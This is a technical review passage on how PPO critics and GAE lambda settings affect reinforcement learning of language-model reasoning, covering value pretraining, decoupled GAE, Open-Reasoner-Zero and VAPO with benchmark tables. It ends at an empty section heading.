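The loss during value pretraining fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. In the fast stage, which Yuan and colleagues call range alignment, the critic's outputs move into the range of the actual rewards, much as in an ordinary warm-up. In the slow stage, which they call knowledge injection, they believe the critic starts to learn which tokens are more advantageous.

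A critic that hasn't been through the fast stage can be very inaccurate. *T1* (2026), a paper on training an agent to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −33.6 at the start of a run without critic warm-up, meaning that the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. In a run with warm-up, explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86, although that run also used different tasks.

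In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest why the critic's outputs might adjust before anything else. A critic usually consists of a language model plus a value head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal state $h_t$ into a prediction $w^\top h_t$. For a prediction error $e_t$, the gradient for the head is $e_t h_t$, while the gradient passed back to the rest of the network is $e_t w$. The weights $w$ are small in a newly added head, so the head gets a much larger gradient than the network behind it. Training usually scales down the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so a large head gradient also shrinks the update to the rest of the network. The head can then adjust the general level of the predictions quickly while the network learns slowly. A critic copied from a reward model already has a trained head, so this may explain less of the curve that Yuan and colleagues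 saw.

To show that the slow stage matters, the researchers started reinforcement learning from critics with different amounts of pretraining. The table gives percentage scores after 100 steps of policy training. Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

| | 50 steps of value pretraining | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
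| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps improved every score, with single-attempt AIME rising by almost ten points. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic starts to overfit after that. Only the single-attempt AIME score clearly supports this, falling five points between 100 and 150 steps while the other three scores barely changed. The table has only one run per setting, so the drop could be due to chance. These results don't establish 100 steps as a general optimum, and *VAPO* used only 50.

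The gain from 50 to 100 steps shows that a longer-trained critic can help the policy learn faster, but not that the critic had learned to judge individual tokens. During the slow stage, the critic could mostly have been learning which prompts were hard, which would also help the policy. A comparison with Monte Carlo values, like the one *VinePPO* used, could have distinguished between these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one.

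Preventing the collapse may not require a critic that has learned anything about tokens. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) studied an agent trained over many turns, with returns between 0 and 1. Without a warm-up, a randomly initialized critic made the policy collapse immediately. Setting the critic's initial bias to 0.1, with no random variation, made it predict 0.1 for everything and protected the policy about as well as a warm-up did. This critic's initial outputs were in the right range, but it had learned nothing about the task. *Darwin Mobile Agent* still recommends a warm-up, in case the chosen constant is wrong.

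The tasks were quite different from AIME problems, but the result suggests that range alignment may contribute most to preventing collapse, while the slower learning makes later training more efficient. Either way, value pretraining corrects only the critic's starting point. The critic keeps learning once the policy begins to change, and if its new targets also use $\lambda=0.95$, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens of a long response.

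## How the final reward fades, and the use of separate λ values (March 2025)

Yuan and colleagues blame PPO's collapse on both the critic's starting point and what they call reward signal decay, in which the final reward fades on its way back to the early tokens of a long response.

### The weight of the reward at each distance

With $\gamma=1$, GAE gives token $t$ the advantage $\sum_l \lambda^l\delta_{t+l}$. The reward $R$ appears only in the last token's temporal-difference error, $\delta_T=R-V_\phi(s_T)$. Its weight in the advantage of token $t$ is therefore $\lambda^{T-t}$, which shrinks exponentially with the distance from the end.

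| | 20 tokens before the end | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward's weight halves about every 14 tokens back from the end. Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, where even the first token received about 9% of the reward, so the setting did little harm.

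It also suited simulated robots, for a different reason. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues interpreted $\lambda$ as an extra discount that cuts off effects more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away, which is 20 steps for $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.95$. A walking robot earns reward for its speed at every step, so it gets plenty of feedback within 20 steps, while a language model in the middle of a proof gets none within 20 tokens.

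### Training the critic on its own predictions

The critic's target is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. Writing out the sum and collecting terms gives

$$\hat V_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_\phi(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

The weights add up to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the reward. At $\lambda=0.95$, half the weight falls on about the next 14 predictions. For a token 100 places before the end, the critic's predictions make up 99.4% of the target.

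Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 everywhere and the answer turns out to be wrong. The target is 0.497 at 100 tokens before the end, but at 1,000 tokens before the end it is 0.5 to more than twenty decimal places. That leaves no error for the regression to correct there, even if the response had no chance of being correct for most of its length. Because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, right and wrong answers usually produce exactly the same target beyond a few hundred tokens from the end. The value loss can therefore be very low even if the critic has learned nothing about the outcome.

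The reward can still reach early tokens indirectly. One batch corrects the predictions near the end, and in the next batch those predictions serve as targets for slightly earlier tokens. Each round carries the information back about 20 tokens on average, so an 8,000-token response would need around 400 rounds, even if the critic fitted every target perfectly. A neural network generalizes across positions, which could speed this up. But prediction errors spread back in the same way, and the policy keeps changing the values the critic has to learn.

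Yuan and colleagues add that bootstrapped regression is a semi-gradient method, meaning that the target depends on the critic's parameters but is held constant when computing the gradient. Such methods tend to be unstable because changing one prediction shifts the targets of the predictions before it.

With $\lambda=1$, the sum disappears and every target is $R$, so critic training is ordinary regression on fixed labels. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) goes through the same algebra and notes that this target, the Monte Carlo return, is an unbiased estimate of the true value. Monte Carlo returns usually have higher variance, but here the reward is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25 regardless of response length.

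### Decoupled GAE

The policy and the critic can use different values of $\lambda$. Decoupled GAE applies the GAE formula to each batch twice, with $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets and a lower value, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues combined this with value pretraining and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

Schulman and colleagues had already used separate $\lambda$ values in their 2015 experiments, before the practice had a name. They fitted the value function to Monte Carlo returns and used lower values of $\lambda$, such as 0.96, for the policy. Bootstrapped targets worked just as well in those experiments, so the results gave no sign that the choice would later matter for tasks where a single reward arrives after thousands of steps.

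Yuan and colleagues keep $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy to reduce variance, and the reduction can be large. If the critic is correct, the temporal-difference errors along a response are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome. In a 2,000-token response with an even chance of success, where each token resolves an equal share of the uncertainty, one token's effect on the chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.011. The advantage estimate for the first token has a standard deviation of 0.5 at $\lambda=1$, 0.08 at $\lambda=0.99$ and 0.036 at $\lambda=0.95$. Its variance is therefore 2,000 times that of the token's own effect at $\lambda=1$ and about 10 times at $\lambda=0.95$.

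A correct critic also makes it safe to ignore distant rewards. As Schulman and colleagues explain, its prediction changes as soon as an action changes the expected future reward, so a delayed effect shows up immediately. The later terms of the sum then contain only noise.

If the critic's predictions are flat, a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 leaves a useful signal only near the end of the response, because a token more than 90 places back gets less than 1% of the reward.

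### When a wrong critic biases the gradient

Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that using "an arbitrary value function" adds no bias to the policy gradient. The claim is correct for $\lambda=1$ but not for the lower $\lambda$ values they recommend.

The correct part rests on a property of baselines. Let $b(s_t)$ be any number that depends only on the state. Its average contribution to the gradient is

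$$\mathbb E_{y_t}\big[b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]=b(s_t)\sum_{y}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. Wang and colleagues give this short derivation, and the 2015 GAE paper proves a more general version. At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, so the critic enters only as a baseline. Its errors add noise, but they can't shift the average gradient.

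The baseline must not depend on the sampled token or on what came after it, so PPO has to compute the advantages before it trains the critic on the same responses. Schulman and colleagues mention the extreme case, where the critic is updated first and fits its batch so well that every temporal-difference error is zero and the policy gradient vanishes.

For $\lambda<1$, let $e(s)=V_\phi(s)-V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error. Substituting this into GAE gives

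$$\hat A_t=\hat A_t^{\pi}-e(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}e(s_{t+k})$$

where $\hat A_t^{\pi}$ is the estimate a perfect critic would give, which is right on average for any $\lambda$. The term $-e(s_t)$ is a baseline and does no harm. But the sum contains errors at states that come after $y_t$, and the choice of $y_t$ affects which states those are. It doesn't cancel in general. The proof in the VC-PPO paper correctly drops the critic's prediction at $s_t$, but the returns that remain in the formula still contain its later predictions.

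Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two tokens, which lead to success 60% and 40% of the time. For the next 100 tokens, the critic swaps these rates, predicting 40% after the better token and 60% after the worse one. At $\lambda=0.95$, the better token gets an average advantage of −0.1 and the worse one +0.1, and more samples will never correct this. At $\lambda=1$, the signs are right on average, even with the same critic.

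Even a constant error in the critic's predictions can matter, because responses end at different points. If every prediction is 0.3 too low, the sum is about −0.3 for a token that continues the reasoning but zero for a token that ends the response. Such a critic pushes the policy towards stopping, and one whose predictions are too high pushes it towards continuing. This generalizes the earlier example in which PPO rewarded a quick wrong guess.

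Schulman and colleagues warned of this bias in 2015. They considered bias more dangerous than variance because, even with unlimited data, the algorithm may converge to a poor solution that isn't a local optimum. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) derived bounds on this bias that depend explicitly on $\lambda$ and the critic's error.

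A weaker version of the claim still holds. The bias depends on how wrong the critic is, not on which $\lambda$ produced its training targets, so using a different $\lambda$ for the critic is harmless in itself. It should help if unbiased targets make the critic more accurate. Yuan and colleagues may have meant only this by "additional bias".

### Scores at two context lengths

The introduction to the VC-PPO paper reports that the two repairs raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but those scores come from runs with different context limits. Yuan and colleagues ran the ablations, including ordinary PPO, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the final comparison with GRPO at 16,000. The results table for that comparison gives the final score as 48.8. All scores are percentages.

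| | Context | AIME, one attempt | AIME, any of 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8,000 | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 8,000 | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| VC-PPO | 8,000 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| GRPO | 16,000 | 38.9 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 12.6 |
| VC-PPO | 16,000 | 48.8 | 73.3 | 48.8 | 12.8 |

At the same context length, the repairs raised the score from 5.6 to 41.9. Most of that gain reverses a collapse, so the comparison with GRPO is more informative. On single attempts at AIME, VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 points with the shorter context limit and by 10 with the longer one.

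The lead didn't carry over to GPQA or Codeforces, where the two methods scored almost the same at 16,000 tokens. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the gap between 73.3 and 70.0 with 32 attempts is one problem. *DAPO* reached 50% from the same base model without a critic, so a critic wasn't necessary to reach this level. The two scores don't show which method is better, though, because the training data and starting points differed.

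### Which λ the policy needs

Yuan and colleagues then kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's, again at 8,000 tokens.

| Policy λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The paper recommends a policy λ of at least 0.95 but below 1. The 12-point drop from 0.99 to 1.0 supports its case for reducing variance in the policy. I would put less weight on the five-point difference between 0.9 and 1.0, because the table has only one run for each setting, and changing the length of value pretraining moved the same score by as much.

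In the paper's ablation, the full method's scores nearly match those for $\lambda=0.99$, although the setup description gives 0.95. The version "without decoupled GAE" matches the run at $\lambda=1.0$ except on Codeforces, where it scores 9.9 instead of 8.4, so it most likely used $\lambda=1$ for both networks.

If so, the test compared two $\lambda$ settings for the policy, with Monte Carlo targets for the critic in each case, and didn't restore the old default of 0.95 for both policy and critic. The paper would then have no run in which a pretrained critic kept learning from targets with $\lambda=0.95$. The formula gives good reason to expect reward decay to hurt such a run, but these scores wouldn't measure how much.

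The sweep also tests no $\lambda$ between 0.99, which reaches back about 100 tokens, and 1, which covers the whole response. *Le Critique* (2026) later found that 0.999888 beat 1.0 on another set of tasks.

The result for λ = 0.95 suggests that the repaired critic did more than supply a baseline, and that its predictions changed in a useful way within responses. At 0.95, practically none of the final reward reaches a token more than a few hundred places from the end, so the policy could learn about its earlier reasoning only from changes in the critic's predictions. If those predictions had stayed flat within each response, PPO would have trained little more than the last hundred tokens, and it would be surprising if that had beaten GRPO, which trains on all of them.

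This is still indirect evidence. The policy uses the same parameters at every position, so updates at the end of a response also change how it writes the beginning. The critic's estimates may also have changed only at a few obvious points in a response, such as when the policy settled on an answer. Comparing those estimates with sampled continuations could have settled this, but Yuan and colleagues don't do so.

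### Open-Reasoner-Zero uses λ = 1 throughout

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that PPO needed neither value pretraining nor separate values of $\lambda$. They set $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic, and trained Qwen2.5 base models without fine-tuning them first. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

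The critic began as a copy of the same base model with a randomly initialized value head, so its first predictions were arbitrary. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, so its early errors can make the policy gradient noisier but don't bias it, even though Yuan and colleagues' account might suggest that such a start would cause trouble.

The training setup dealt with much of that noise. In each round the policy generated 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, 8,192 in all, then took one optimization step. The critic took 12 steps on the same data, at five times the learning rate, so it could catch up quickly. Hu and colleagues argue that this much data makes the variance tolerable, so the unbiased setting is better.

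Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 36.0% on AIME 2025, 92.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe, applied to the same base model, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a tenth as many training steps, though the amount of computation per step depends on the batch. Its last 100 steps used 13,000 hard prompts, each of which the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

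Hu and colleagues also tested the released DAPO model, which scored 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.9% on AIME 2025, about the same as their own model. DAPO did far worse on GPQA Diamond, at 16.0%, but that gap is weak evidence about whether a critic helps. Hu and colleagues noticed that DAPO tended to answer multiple-choice questions with whole numbers, probably because every answer in its training data had been converted to an integer.

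In the published version of the paper, Hu and colleagues report that the recipe also worked in other domains and with other model families, without changes to the algorithm.

An AIME score of 48.1% with $\lambda=1$ is hard to reconcile with the 29.4% in the VC-PPO ablation. The experiments differ in their data, starting models, context limits and length of training, any of which could matter. Batch size plausibly explains part of the gap, because the drawback of $\lambda=1$ is noise, and averaging over thousands of responses reduces noise. If so, $\lambda=1$ can work for the policy but needs more data for each update, and a lower $\lambda$ saves data if the critic is good enough.

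Open-Reasoner-Zero does agree with Yuan and colleagues that the old default of $\lambda=0.95$ works poorly. With that setting, the reward rose much more slowly and response length collapsed. Hu and colleagues didn't initialize their critic from a reward model, so response length can collapse in PPO without that initialization. The comparison apparently changed $\lambda$ for both networks, so it doesn't show whether the critic's targets or the policy's advantages caused these problems.

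### What the Open-Reasoner-Zero critic learned

Hu and colleagues argue that their critic did learn to assign credit, because it gave lower values to repetitive text than to coherent reasoning. In one repetitive response, the policy worked out the expected number of neighbouring red and black cards in a shuffled deck dealt in a circle, then wrote the same fraction over and over until the response ended. In working notes from February 2025, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) had already published a picture of the critic's output at each token of a bad, repetitive response and called it a sign that the critic had learned credit assignment "very well".

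The picture shows that the predictions changed within a response, so this critic wasn't merely a prompt-level baseline. But endless repetition is an easily recognized sign of failure. VinePPO's ranking test required critics to choose between several plausible next steps, which is much harder, and Hu and colleagues report no comparable test.

Hu and colleagues also compared PPO's advantages for all tokens after the start of a repetitive passage with those GRPO would have given the same tokens. PPO's were more negative during most of the 7-billion-parameter model's training. They attribute this to the critic's low values for repetition, but at $\lambda=1$ the advantage is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, so a lower value makes it *less* negative. If the critic predicts 0.6 before a loop and 0.05 inside it, and the answer is wrong ($R=0$), the tokens before the loop get −0.6 and those inside it get −0.05.

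The difference probably has another cause, which may be how the two methods treat prompts on which every response fails. GRPO gives all those responses an advantage of zero, whereas PPO still gives a negative advantage wherever the critic predicts some chance of success. The two methods also rescale their advantages differently, GRPO within each group and PPO across the whole batch.

PPO was clearly more stable in this setup. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO broke down after about 240 steps, while PPO continued normally. GRPO's reward became erratic, and almost all its responses turned repetitive and ran into the length limit. PPO's better baseline may partly explain the difference. GRPO's loss may also have contributed, because it averages within each response and so gives every token in a long, repetitive failure a smaller penalty. *DAPO* changed that averaging and trained well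 without a critic, so GRPO's breakdown isn't strong evidence for the value of token-level credit.

Setting $\lambda=1$ also limits what any critic can contribute. If its prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.05 when a loop starts, the fall doesn't affect the advantage of the token that started the loop. That token gets −0.6, the same as a harmless token a thousand places earlier where the critic also predicted 0.6. At $\lambda=0.95$, the token that started the loop would get −0.55, a token ten places earlier −0.33, and the harmless one almost nothing. The policy can use the drop in the critic's prediction only if its $\lambda$ is below 1, but with a fixed $\lambda$ the share of the final reward that reaches the start of the response still depends on its length.

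## VAPO and a λ that depends on response length (April 2025)

With $\lambda=0.99$, GAE reaches about 100 tokens ahead. That covers all of a short answer but only 1% of a 10,000-token chain of thought, and a training batch often contains both. In April 2025, several ByteDance researchers who had worked on VC-PPO published *VAPO* (Value-model-based Augmented PPO), which sets the policy's $\lambda$ for each response according to its length. With this and six other changes to PPO, Qwen2.5-32B scored 60% on AIME 2024, ten points more than with DAPO.

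### One λ for short and long responses

Yue and colleagues argue that a fixed $\lambda$ makes the advantages of short responses too noisy and those of long responses too biased. The earlier example of a correct critic, even odds and tokens that each resolve an equal share of the uncertainty illustrates the effect on noise. With $\lambda=1$, the first token's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.5 at any length. With $\lambda=0.99$, this falls by a third to 0.33 in a 100-token response and by 93% to 0.035 in a 10,000-token response.

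The bias goes the other way. With $\lambda=0.99$, the final reward still has 37% of its weight at the first token of the 100-token response, so the outcome can partly correct a critic that is wrong. In the 10,000-token response, it has practically none. The critic's share of the estimate grows with length and passes 99% at about 460 tokens. Yue and colleagues describe the critic's errors as accumulating over a long response, which isn't quite right, because the later predictions enter the advantage as a weighted average, and an average of errors is never larger than the largest of them.

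The case for adapting $\lambda$ to response length depends on the critic being wrong. A perfect critic adds no bias at any $\lambda$, so $\lambda=0$ would be the least noisy choice for every response. VAPO, however, suggests that a fixed $\lambda$ may adapt badly to different lengths even if the critic is perfect.

### Deriving the rule

Over a long response, the weights that GAE puts on successive temporal-difference errors add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which measures how far ahead the estimate reaches. *VAPO* makes this horizon a fixed share $\alpha$ of the response length $l$:

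$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\lambda^k=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha l\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

Yue and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.05$, so the horizon is 5% of the response.

| Response length | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Horizon in tokens | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Weight of the final reward at the first token | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

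The old default of 0.95 reappears at 400 tokens. Shorter responses get a lower $\lambda$ than that and longer ones a higher $\lambda$.

The rule fails for responses shorter than 20 tokens, because $1/(\alpha l)$ exceeds 1 and $\lambda$ becomes negative. A 10-token response would get $\lambda=-1$, and GAE would alternately add and subtract the errors. An implementation therefore needs a lower bound on $\lambda$. Wei and colleagues, who used the rule on simulated control tasks with episodes as short as five steps, set $\lambda$ to zero whenever the formula gave a negative value. The problem probably made little difference to VAPO, since reasoning about an AIME problem rarely takes fewer than 20 tokens.

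The last row of the table hardly changes with length. The final reward's weight at the first token is $\lambda^{l-1}$, and for a long response

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\Big)^{l}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

which doesn't contain $l$. At $\alpha=0.05$ it is $e^{-20}$, or two billionths. For a token whose distance from the end is a fraction $f$ of the response, the weight is about $e^{-f/\alpha}$. It falls to a half at 3.5% of the response from the end and to 1% at 23%.

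In a 10,000-token response, at least 1% of the reward therefore reaches each of the last 2,300 tokens, compared with the last 90 at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95. The advantages of the other 7,700 tokens still depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions. If those predictions are flat over that stretch, the advantages are close to zero.

Choosing $\lambda$ from the finished length can also bias the advantage estimates. Ordinary GAE with a perfect critic is right on average because each later TD error averages zero, whatever came before it. If the weight on an error depends on how the response continues, the weighted errors may no longer average zero. Suppose a token doesn't change the chance of success, which is 50%. Fifty tokens later, the policy either finds a short correct solution that ends at 400 tokens or starts on a wrong one that runs to 10,000. The critic's value correctly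 jumps by +0.5 or −0.5. With $\alpha=0.05$, the rise gets a weight of 0.08 and the drop 0.90, so the token's advantage averages −0.21 instead of zero. This bias cancels out of the gradient only if the alternative tokens would have led to the same mix of lengths and outcomes. If wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones, the rule will tend to weight drops in value more heavily than rises.

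### Larger values of α

Most researchers who adopted the rule in 2026 chose a much larger $\alpha$. Shen and colleagues use 1.5, and so does *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the effect of this change. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the first token's advantage, again assuming a correct critic and even odds.

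| | λ at 10,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token | Reward's weight halfway | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.08 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.9995 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

At $\alpha=1.5$ the first token receives about half of the final reward directly. The original derivation no longer makes sense at this value, because $l$ weights of at most 1 can't add up to $1.5\,l$. The rule still sets how much of the reward reaches the first token, and that may be the better way to think of it. The side effect also shrinks, with the average error in the example above falling from −0.21 to −0.02.

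A $\lambda$ closer to 1 makes credit assignment less precise. As *TPPO* (2026) explains, a change in the critic's value $\ell$ tokens ahead enters a token's advantage with weight $\lambda^\ell$. If the critic's prediction drops sharply in a 10,000-token response, the drop enters the advantage of a token 500 places earlier with a weight of 37% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 97% at $\alpha=1.5$. With the larger $\alpha$, the critic serves mainly as a baseline and can do little to distinguish the harmful token from its neighbours.

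Wei and colleagues compared three values of $\alpha$ with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, averaging scores over five test sets and three runs. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the critic was given the reference solution. With 16 responses per update, $\alpha=0.1$ scored 44.7%, $\alpha=0.5$ scored 45.2% and $\alpha=1.5$ scored 44.3%. With 1,024 responses, the scores were 46.3%, 48.1% and 47.9%. More data averages out noise but not the critic's bias, so relying heavily on the critic does more harm as batches grow. VAPO uses $\alpha=0.05$, so it relies on the critic more than any setting in this test.

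On the simulated control tasks, switching from $\alpha=1.5$ to $\lambda=1$ changed the score by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least in those tasks, the critic at $\alpha=1.5$ contributed almost nothing beyond a good baseline.

### The other changes in VAPO

Three of VAPO's seven changes concern the critic. Two of them, value pretraining and decoupled GAE, come from VC-PPO. The third sets the policy's λ according to response length, which controls how much the policy update relies on the critic's value estimates. The other four changes would also work without a critic.

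Two of these come from DAPO: a token-level loss, which weights every token in the batch equally, and a higher upper clipping bound of 0.28.

The third is an ordinary language-modelling loss on correct responses, added with a weight of 0.1 so that the policy partly imitates its own successes. Most responses to hard problems fail, and Yue and colleagues wanted to get more out of the few that succeed. The loss raises the probability of every token in a correct response, with equal weight on each, and doesn't involve the critic. The outcome can therefore influence the early tokens directly, whereas under the length rule their training signal comes almost entirely from the critic.

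The last change is group sampling. VAPO draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, while ordinary PPO in these experiments drew one response to each of 8,192, for the same total. Yue and colleagues found that groups worked slightly better, even though VAPO's critic already supplies a baseline. They attribute this to the contrast between right and wrong responses to the same prompt.

### Results on AIME 2024

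The scores below come from Qwen2.5-32B without any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They are percentages of AIME 2024 problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts.

| | Score | Drop from full VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 | 55 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe (GRPO) | 47 | 13 |
| DAPO | 50 | 10 |
| VAPO | 60 | – |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
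| VAPO without length-adaptive GAE | 45 | 15 |
| VAPO without the higher upper clip | 46 | 14 |
| VAPO without token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| VAPO without the loss on correct answers | 54 | 6 |
| VAPO without group sampling | 55 | 5 |

VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many update steps and reached its own best score within 5,000 steps. Three runs of the full method peaked between 60 and 61, and none crashed. This is unusually good evidence of stability, since papers in this literature commonly report one run per setting. The narrow range also suggests that the five-point drops at the bottom of the table are more than chance, although a weakened version of the method may vary more from run to run than the full one.

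### Reading the leave-one-out scores

Each of the last seven rows gives VAPO's score with one component removed, not what that component would add on its own. The seven drops sum to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between VAPO and ordinary PPO, so they can't be separate contributions to that gap. When a run collapses, it also loses whatever the remaining components would have added. Without value pretraining, for example, the other six together raised PPO only from 5 to 11.

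In the run without decoupled GAE, which scored 33, a pretrained critic kept learning from bootstrapped targets. The VC-PPO paper probably had no such run. Yue and colleagues attribute the lower score to the reward fading, which implies that the critic's targets used a $\lambda$ below 1, but they don't give the value.

Removing the length rule presumably restored the fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 used in ordinary PPO and VC-PPO. Because the rule raises $\lambda$ above 0.95 for any response longer than 400 tokens, the 15-point gain could come from adapting to length or simply from a higher $\lambda$. A run with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.998 would have helped to separate these explanations. In the VC-PPO experiments, raising $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 0.99 gained less than a point, but even 0.99 reaches back only about 100 tokens.

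The nearest comparison for judging how much the critic added over a good critic-free method is between DAPO, which scores 50, and a version of VAPO without the loss on correct answers, which scores 54. Both use groups of 16, token-level loss and the higher clip. DAPO also discards prompts with uniform results and penalizes overlong answers, which VAPO doesn't list among its changes, so the critic may have added somewhat more than four points. But Yue and colleagues took DAPO's score from the earlier paper, and differences between the two training systems could account for a few points either way.

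None of these scores measures credit assignment. Yue and colleagues attribute VAPO's faster progress to the critic's "more granular signals", but they plot response length, reward and the policy's entropy during training, not the critic's accuracy. They never compare the critic with Monte Carlo values, which *VinePPO* had done six months earlier. The collapse without pretraining shows that a bad critic can ruin a run, but not that a good one identifies which tokens affect the outcome.

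VAPO also provides indirect evidence in favour of its critic, with the same weakness as the evidence for VC-PPO's. When VAPO was trained without the loss on correct answers, the only direct training signal for the first three-quarters of a response came from changes in the critic's predictions, and that version still beat DAPO.

### Two theoretical critiques

In mid-2025, Jintian Shao and Yiming Cheng published two short papers under the same title, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*. The first, from May, has five other co-authors. Neither paper reports experiments.

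The May paper consists mostly of open questions. Its best points, all of which hold up, are that the length rule is a heuristic, that results may be sensitive to $\alpha$, and that seven changes made at once may interact in ways nobody understands. *VAPO* assumes that the horizon should grow in proportion to length and doesn't show that this is optimal. Later researchers changed $\alpha$ by a factor of 30, and the leave-one-out scores show that the changes interact. But the paper carelessly and wrongly describes DAPO as a way of training on human preferences, and group sampling as grouping problems by type or difficulty.

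In the June paper's more developed argument, an early token in a long response changes the chance of success very little, so the critic's predictions before and after it will differ by a tiny amount, probably less than the critic's errors. If a 10,000-token response starts with a 50% chance of success and every token resolves an equal share of the uncertainty, one token's effect has a standard deviation of 0.005. The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested on short solutions had an average error of 0.11.

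This comparison overstates the problem. Neighbouring states differ by one token, so the critic's errors on them are probably similar and largely cancel in the difference. GAE also adds up changes over its whole horizon, and over 500 tokens the true value changes by about 0.11, the same size as that critic's error. In real reasoning the changes are probably less even. Most steps in the *VinePPO* examples left the value unchanged and a few changed it a lot, and a large jump is easier to detect. The comparison still gives reason to doubt that a critic could rank individual tokens early in a long response.

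A plot in *SPPO* (2026) supports the worry. A PPO critic trained with a context of 8,192 tokens gave distinct predictions for correct and incorrect responses only near the end of the responses. If VAPO's critic behaved the same way, most tokens would have received almost no signal at $\alpha=0.05$. The plot can't show whether the critic was slow to detect the difference or whether the outcome was still undecided until then.

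Shao and Cheng's second argument is that a critic may miss sharp drops in value. One wrong step can ruin a proof, but neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the critic may average over the drop and its values may barely change near the wrong step. This is plausible but not a firm limit. Language models routinely change their predictions sharply after a single word such as "not", and the Open-Reasoner-Zero critic gave much lower values once a response started repeating itself. A bigger difficulty may be that long responses rarely share a state. Some of these drops are also shallower than in a formal proof, because the policy can recover from its mistakes.

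The paper's strongest point is that no choice of $\lambda$ can create token-level credit if the critic's predictions don't already contain it, because GAE only reweights changes in those predictions and the final reward. VAPO's policy depends on the critic even more than the paper suggests. The paper claims that for very long responses $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the advantages therefore come to resemble Monte Carlo estimates. However, the number of steps back to the first token grows just as fast, so the reward's weight at that token stays at two billionths.

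### Attempts to reproduce VAPO

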